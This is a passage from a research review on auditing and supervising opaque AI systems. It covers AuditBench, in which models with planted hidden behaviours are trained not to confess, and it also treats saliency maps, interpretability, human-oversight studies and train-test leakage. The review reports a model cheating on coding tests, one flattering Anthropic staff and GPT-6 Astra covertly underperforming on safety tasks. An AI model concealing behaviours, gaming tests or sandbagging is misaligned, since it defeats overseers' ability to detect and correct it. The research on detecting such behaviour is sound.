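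The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant misbehaved, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the assistant misbehave. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder method trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. The team made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method, for a total of 56.

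The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and change the target's standing instructions, and in most set-ups it had one more tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator did 16 runs on each model in each of the 13 set-ups, more than 11,000 in total.

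Three of the extra tools are black-box methods. In *prefilling*, the investigator writes the opening words of the target's answer and the target continues it. In *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside any chat. The team tried each tool alone and with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts.

The white-box tools work on the target's activations:

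- Steering records how activations differ between two contrasting sets of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adds the difference back in while the target responds.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features", of which only a few are active at once, so that people can label them.
- The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into predicted words, as if the computation had ended there.
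- An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in plain words.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, no helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
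| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not require access to a model's internals. The five white-box set-ups, which included two versions of steering, helped on average only with models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training. After the harsher training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 points on the conversation models.

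Extra information could make the investigator worse. Steering the targets toward honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead. For the model that cheats on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. It also wasted black-box tools, never using plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. So the experiment measures the investigator's skill as well as its access, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

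One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, much like the chatbot Casper and colleagues imagined, which flatters users according to their politics. None of the white-box tools helped auditors find this behaviour, although inspecting the activations should in theory be enough to detect it. With user sampling and a helper, auditors found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The white-box tools did better on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Auditors found that behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used helpers.

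These results don't show that a chat window is enough for an auditor. Prefilling and text completion are black-box methods, but ordinary chat interfaces don't offer them, and a developer can withhold them. The first row of the table covers auditors limited to conversation.

### Weights and training data

The investigator did not see the target's training data in any of the 13 set-ups, so AuditBench tests what access to activations adds when the data are hidden. The data would surely have made the task easy, because anyone who opened the 40,000 documents could read about the behaviour.

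The best black-box tools seem to work by recovering some of the training data. When the model trained to flatter Anthropic had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. Text completion with a helper did best on the models that had learned from documents, finding the behaviour in 86.6% of runs after the milder training and 82.6% after the harsher. For planted faults like these, training data are probably more useful to an auditor than weights. That may not be true of faults that nobody wrote down, such as the asthma rule, which the pneumonia records contained only as a pattern spread over thousands of patients.

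Internal access clearly outperformed prompting in one experiment. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did. But this approach requires the earlier version of the model as well as the final one, so an outside auditor would have to ask for both.

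### How saliency maps work

*Feature attribution* is a common tool for models that classify images or score applicants. It is a type of post-hoc explanation that gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. For an image, these numbers form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

The simplest version uses the gradient, which here measures how the score responds to a slight change in an input rather than in a number inside the model. For the lender's three-input formula, the gradient is 4 for income, 10 for years in the job and −60 for missed payments, for every applicant. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's own value gives 160, 30 and −60. Their sum, 130, is the difference between the applicant's score of 430 and the starting score of 300.

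Gradients can mislead when a model's response levels off. Suppose a different lender takes off 60 points for the first missed payment and nothing for any later ones. For an applicant with three missed payments, a slightly larger or smaller number would change nothing, so the gradient is zero and missed payments appear not to matter. *Integrated Gradients* corrects this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline b to the real input x:

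attribution = (x − b) × average gradient between b and x

With a baseline of no missed payments, the gradient is −60 for the first third of the path and zero for the rest. The average gradient is −20, and multiplying it by the 3 missed payments gives −60, which matches the 60 points the applicant lost.

Other methods are variations on this. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of an image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, near the output, so it marks regions instead of single pixels. All of these methods require white-box access.

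### Whether the maps respond to the model

A saliency map can look convincing without having much to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. By the end the network had lost everything it learned in training, so a map that explained the original network should have changed completely.

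The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM each produced nearly the same map throughout. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The split between pixels that counted for the answer and pixels that counted against it became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph because the method multiplies by the input, which carries the input's shapes into the map.

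In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the picture, as if the network had recognised it. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produces very similar pictures. When guided backpropagation highlights the outline of a tumour, it could therefore be showing a doctor little more than the edges in the image.

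*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, any reasonable map will highlight that object, whatever the weights are. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the test. This supports the method for that kind of image, but it doesn't much help someone with an X-ray, who has no independent way to know what the right map would look like.

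### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Auditors want a map to reveal *shortcuts* as well as respond to the model's weights. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but has no sound connection with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in models that estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade X-rays of knees and identify dog breeds. In the hand images, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of a child before puberty. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

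The researchers confirmed that a model had learned a shortcut by adding the cue to images that lacked it and counting how often the model switched to the matching answer. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

When the faulty hand model received an image with the tag, the attribution maps mostly highlighted the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, three of the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 against an ideal map that marks only the tag, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag when a sound model received the image, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

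An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps from the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The study treats this as a failure of all four methods, which is a little harsh on the first three, since its own rule of thumb counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance and their maps did differ. But a hospital has no sound version of its model to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag can hardly point to the tag.

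Two other types of explanation had the same weakness. Concept activation measures how much a model's answer depends on an idea the user defines, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps, but only if the user thought to test for them. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected an answer, so an auditor needs the training data as well as the weights. They helped only if the user already knew which image to ask about.

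Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. With any of the three types of explanation it fell to 3, so people became less sure but didn't reject the model. It fell to 2 only when the researchers had both warned people about possible shortcuts and given them concept-activation explanations. In an earlier experiment with a planted background, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants were also unsure about the faulty model but did not reject it outright.

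*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some types may detect shortcuts the user doesn't know about. That may be right, since the maps did differ. But the measure scores the explanations themselves, and the harder problem in the 2022 study was getting people to act on them.

The maps are also less useful than they seem when an auditor does suspect something. With only black-box access, the auditor can paste the tag onto some images and see whether the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which of their own models were faulty.

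### Reading a large model from inside

Labels for a model's internal parts would help auditors find faults they don't already suspect, because they could read through the labels without starting from a guess. Researchers actively debate how close they are to producing such labels.

Researchers first hoped that each neuron in a model would stand for one concept. Then they found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. From 2023 many turned to sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong over the next two years. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.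 Lie detectors built from such features generally did no better than simpler methods. The autoencoder's poor results in AuditBench are consistent with these problems.

In 2026 some researchers returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so the autoencoder, an extra network, may not be necessary. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that a neuron that fires for both cats and cars detects pointed shapes. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces, but not for a snail's shell.

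In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, the preliminary estimate is that about 90% of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that roughly 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

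The sampling error in these figures is small, since a sample of 500 puts the 70% within about four points of the true share. The problem is what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. "Pointed shapes", for example, covers a great deal. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% also isn't a like-for-like comparison, but still considers the work an important update.

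Nanda's other objection matters more for auditing. A list of what each neuron does leaves out what neurons do together, so a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something dangerous when it fires with another. An auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour needs a complete account, and labels for 90% of the neurons would not provide one. Labels could still give auditors very good leads.

In a November 2026 post quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI could not establish the exact cause even with access to the model's weights, training data and training process, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

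### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Fine-tuning for a single purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, while a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Planted behaviours can also be described in a sentence, because someone had to write them down before planting them.

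AuditBench's rules also favour the investigator. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly accuse a model that has none. An investigator succeeds if one guess in ten is right, but a hospital would not rehire an auditor who made ten allegations, nine of them false.

The planted flaws are harder to detect in one respect, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas nobody trained the pneumonia networks to hide the asthma rule.

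These differences make the absolute success rates nearly useless as a forecast. Averaged across tools, the success rate for the same 14 behaviours in the same base model was 51.3% or 22.2%, depending only on how the team had planted and hidden them. Nobody knows whether the rate for natural faults would fall within that range. The ranking of tools isn't stable either. On the hardest group of models, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

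Failures to find a planted flaw are more informative, at least when nobody tried to hide the flaw. Participants in the 2022 study had saliency maps of a model that followed a planted cue more than 85% of the time, and they still didn't reject the model. There is little reason to expect the same maps to expose a fainter cue that entered the data by accident.

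## Experiments on people who supervise opaque systems

An auditor may have weeks to examine a system, but the people who supervise it in daily use often have a minute or less for each case. Several research teams have tested whether supervisors catch more mistakes when they can see how a system works or read reasons for its answers. The researchers give participants advice that is sometimes wrong, vary what else is on the screen, and count how often participants follow the wrong advice.

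### The three-bathroom apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 online workers to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model, a weighted sum like the lender's formula. Some could read the formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

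People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

To test whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who were shown the formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. This happened in both experiments, the first with 1,250 people and the second with 750 people and prices closer to the American average. The published test statistics imply a modest gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

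In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the formula's numbers were overloaded with information and might not notice the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse without the message, as before, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown.

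The participants were lay people with a few minutes' practice on a single model, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms at once. But the researchers had designed the trap by reading the formula, which showed them where the model would go wrong. The formula helped them find faults in advance, yet it hindered participants who were working through cases. Rudin's argument for interpretable models is therefore stronger for audits than for supervision.

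### Agreement and accuracy

Many earlier studies had found that explanations make people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy.

Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the AI is right in a share a of cases. An explanation makes people accept its advice more often, by r percentage points when the advice is right and by w points when it is wrong. Then

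change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

In one of the earlier studies, an AI identified deceptive hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people working alone were 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. If an explanation made people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, they would gain 8.7 points of accuracy from correct advice and lose 1.3 from wrong advice. Their accuracy would rise by 7.4 points, even though they would be no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would not improve their accuracy.

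Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, where the AI was 84% accurate, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT), where it was 65% accurate. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument written by a person for the LSAT questions.

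On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with added highlights for the AI's chosen answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or LSAT questions either. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have taught them to distrust it.

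Language models can write explanations that are much more fluent than a set of highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding written explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. People also took longer to decide with explanations, so laziness can't be the only reason they agreed.

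Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not check the answers. They gave groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering, while others saw arguments that a second model wrote afterward.

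| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this weakly for one-sided arguments and not for traces, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also recommend giving arguments on both sides, which had the best result on wrong answers. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a fall of 7 points is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by explaining the AI's two most likely answers, and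 it did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested professionals rather than online workers. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

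When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The abstract reports no readings made without suggestions, so the figures don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

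A study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham compared readings with and without a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers reviewed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Where it had flagged healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when working alone. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten readers and 14 cases of each kind. Still, the difference makes sense, because a false alarm gives a radiologist a particular spot to inspect and dismiss, whereas nothing marks a cancer the tool has missed, just as nothing marks a missing precedent in a lawyer's AI draft.

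Experienced readers seem less likely to be misled by an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had correctly classified a breast image still changed the patient's care to fit a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

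*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice from AI. The researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without an explanation. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Each saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray, and for this model they highlighted signs of age, such as thin bones, instead of the lungs.

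Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. Adding heat maps to the biased models made a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point loss. These maps highlighted the wrong part of the body, which is about as revealing as a heat map can be.

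Heat maps also add little to good AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement over the prediction alone.

The best medical result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 published cases to 101 American radiologists in four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2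 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, though the second difference could be as small as 0.3 points.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their view that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text accompanying it was correct. When the diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when both were right. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning would surely have hesitated more when it was faulty. GPT-4 was also right on one more case when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning seems to have come mainly from better advice and from radiologists' greater willingness to follow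 it when it was right.

The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists chose that entry at least 63.3% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

All of these doctors were working on test cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious error.

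### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves, the effort of using the explanation, and the benefit of being right. In experiments where people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and it fell when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers.

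An AI can save a person work on a maze, because finding a route takes a while but checking one takes seconds. A heat map over an X-ray doesn't save a doctor the same work, since the doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the AI is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's general argument from 2024 that explanations rarely make a person and an AI better together than either alone, because they don't help the person verify the answer.

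LSAT questions are similar to mazes in that everything needed to test an argument is on the page. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw explanations from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Greater trust alone could not have improved both rates. This is the clearest evidence that explanations can help people find errors, although people still missed more than half of them. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations on LSAT questions, so the type of task alone doesn't determine whether explanations help.

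People can also check an answer without any account of how the AI reached it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants vetted AI-generated answers against a document. A tool that found relevant passages helped them work faster than with the whole document, at comparable quality. A language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also made them faster, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate. The passages revealed nothing about the AI's workings, so supervisors may need material to check the output against more than they need to understand the model. However, supplying that material doesn't ensure that people will use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the sources they receive.

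### Rules that rely on a supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, public benefits and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

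The experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. The warning that worked in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues appeared on the screen with the unusual apartment and named what was unusual about it, rather than giving a general caution about trusting models. A developer could build such a warning only for cases that a person or another program can recognise as unusual.

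The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published a supervisory toolkit for AI in 2026. According to Mondaq, it distinguishes four levels of human involvement. Two are familiar: a human in the loop must approve each action, and a human on the loop can only step in to stop one. The toolkit adds a level with more human involvement, where a human in control chooses whether to use the system's output, and a level with none, where the human is out of the loop and the system acts alone.

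Most of the experiments put people in control, because participants gave their own answers after seeing the AI's. Palod's students, who accepted or rejected an answer, were closer to being in the loop. Nobody in these studies was on the loop, where an action goes ahead if the supervisor fails to notice a problem, as can happen with the operator of a self-driving test car. The results therefore come from the arrangements that give people the most say, and supervision on the loop may well work worse. The toolkit acknowledges that overseers can be prone to automation bias, and it tells firms to consider whether those overseers have the skills and knowledge for the job.

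In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that a nominal supervisor makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails, which shields the agency that bought it and the company that sold it. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

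A calculation from Spitzer's results supports Green. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but also between 6% and 9% of its right ones. If they rejected answers at the same rates with a system that was wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, they would reject three or four wrong answers and six to nine right ones, so the system would do better without them. People would probably adjust as they came to know the system, but they might do so by rejecting fewer answers of both kinds, right and wrong.

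The best reply to Green is that how well supervision works depends greatly on its design. It can affect people's performance to have them write down an estimate first, show them a well-placed warning or give them a passage to check against, and a rule can require such measures. Supervisors also do more than filter errors. Wood and Rebera argue that people can take responsibility for a decision and respond to morally important details that nobody could have programmed in. A benefits officer may see that a claimant missed a deadline because of a death in the family, even if the system has no field for it.

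This reply is persuasive for supervisors who have the time, information and authority to act, but an agency can't know whether its supervisors catch errors until it tests them. It could test them by slipping cases with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they find, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, but Green's proposal would, because an agency would have to show that its supervision works before relying on it.

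## Re-examined models: when test answers leak into training

Anyone who audits, buys or supervises an AI system probably starts from a published accuracy figure, which train–test leakage can inflate.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, two from each of 5,000 patients. A developer puts a random 80% of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set. For each test image, there is an 80% chance that the same patient's other X-ray is in the training set, where the model can learn to link that patient's ribs or pacemaker with the diagnosis. If the model is right about 95% of these familiar patients and 75% of new ones, then

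measured accuracy = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

A clinic that installs the model will get 75% accuracy, because all its patients are new to the model. With five X-rays per patient instead of two, only about one test image in 600 would come from a patient with no images in the training set, and the measured accuracy would be almost 95%. The developer could have avoided this by putting all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, but the finished model doesn't show how the images were split.

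### Three kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide leakage into three kinds.

In the first kind of leakage, researchers do not cleanly separate the training data from the test data. Some studies have no test set, and some have the same record in both sets. Others separate the data too late, after using all of it to fill in missing values or choose the model's inputs. Suppose a team has 10,000 meaningless measurements on each of 100 patients. By luck, a few will match the diagnosis quite well. If the team picks the best matches across all 100 patients and only then sets 20 patients aside for testing, those measurements will seem to predict the diagnoses of those 20 too, because the team used their data to choose the measurements.

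The second kind is an illegitimate feature, an input that gives away the answer or would be missing in real use. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this kind any further, because judging which inputs are legitimate takes knowledge of the particular field.

In the third kind, the test data don't represent the cases the researchers make claims about. A model meant to predict the future may be tested on cases older than its training data. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The hospital's X-rays are another example, since the developer's claim is about new patients and most of the test patients are not new.

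This third kind is broad and includes biased sampling, which earlier writers did not count as leakage. Whether it is present depends on what the researchers claim. A model tested only in Ohio has leakage if the researchers say it works throughout America, but not if they say it works in Ohio.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 their project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 41 such reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. The share of faulty papers ranged from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. These counts don't show how common leakage is overall, since the list includes only reviews that found errors. They are probably also too low for the fields they cover, because most of the reviewers read the papers without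 checking the code.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had begun to make these predictions from data such as national income and poverty rates, and several reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models were superior, and only those four contained leakage.

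Three of the four papers mishandled missing values. One team filled the gaps in its training and test data together, and the other two papers wrongly reused a dataset whose gaps had been filled in. If a country's income is missing for one year, software can estimate it from the other records. When those records include the test data, the estimate may carry information about the test data into training. The fourth paper used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

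After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Political scientists had designed the regressions to explain past wars rather than to make predictions.

Leakage had also affected the regressions, but complex models tended to pick up more spurious patterns because they can fit more patterns in general. Rudin argues that interpretable models often do about as well as black boxes. When a black box does seem more accurate, leakage is one possible reason.

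The corrected comparison is less precise than it looks, because civil wars are rare. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers did not report uncertainty when they compared models.

All four faulty papers had appeared in leading journals. According to the project page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan found them because the researchers had published their code and data. The journals' reviewers understandably missed the errors, because journals often don't ask for code during review and checking it takes a lot of time.

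### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A model can also learn where an image came from instead of what it shows. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept each patient's X-rays in a single set, which avoided the fault in the first example. But 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's.

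The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. A peer review then prompted the researchers to try a trivial model that ignored the image and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient, and this model reached an AUC of 0.861.

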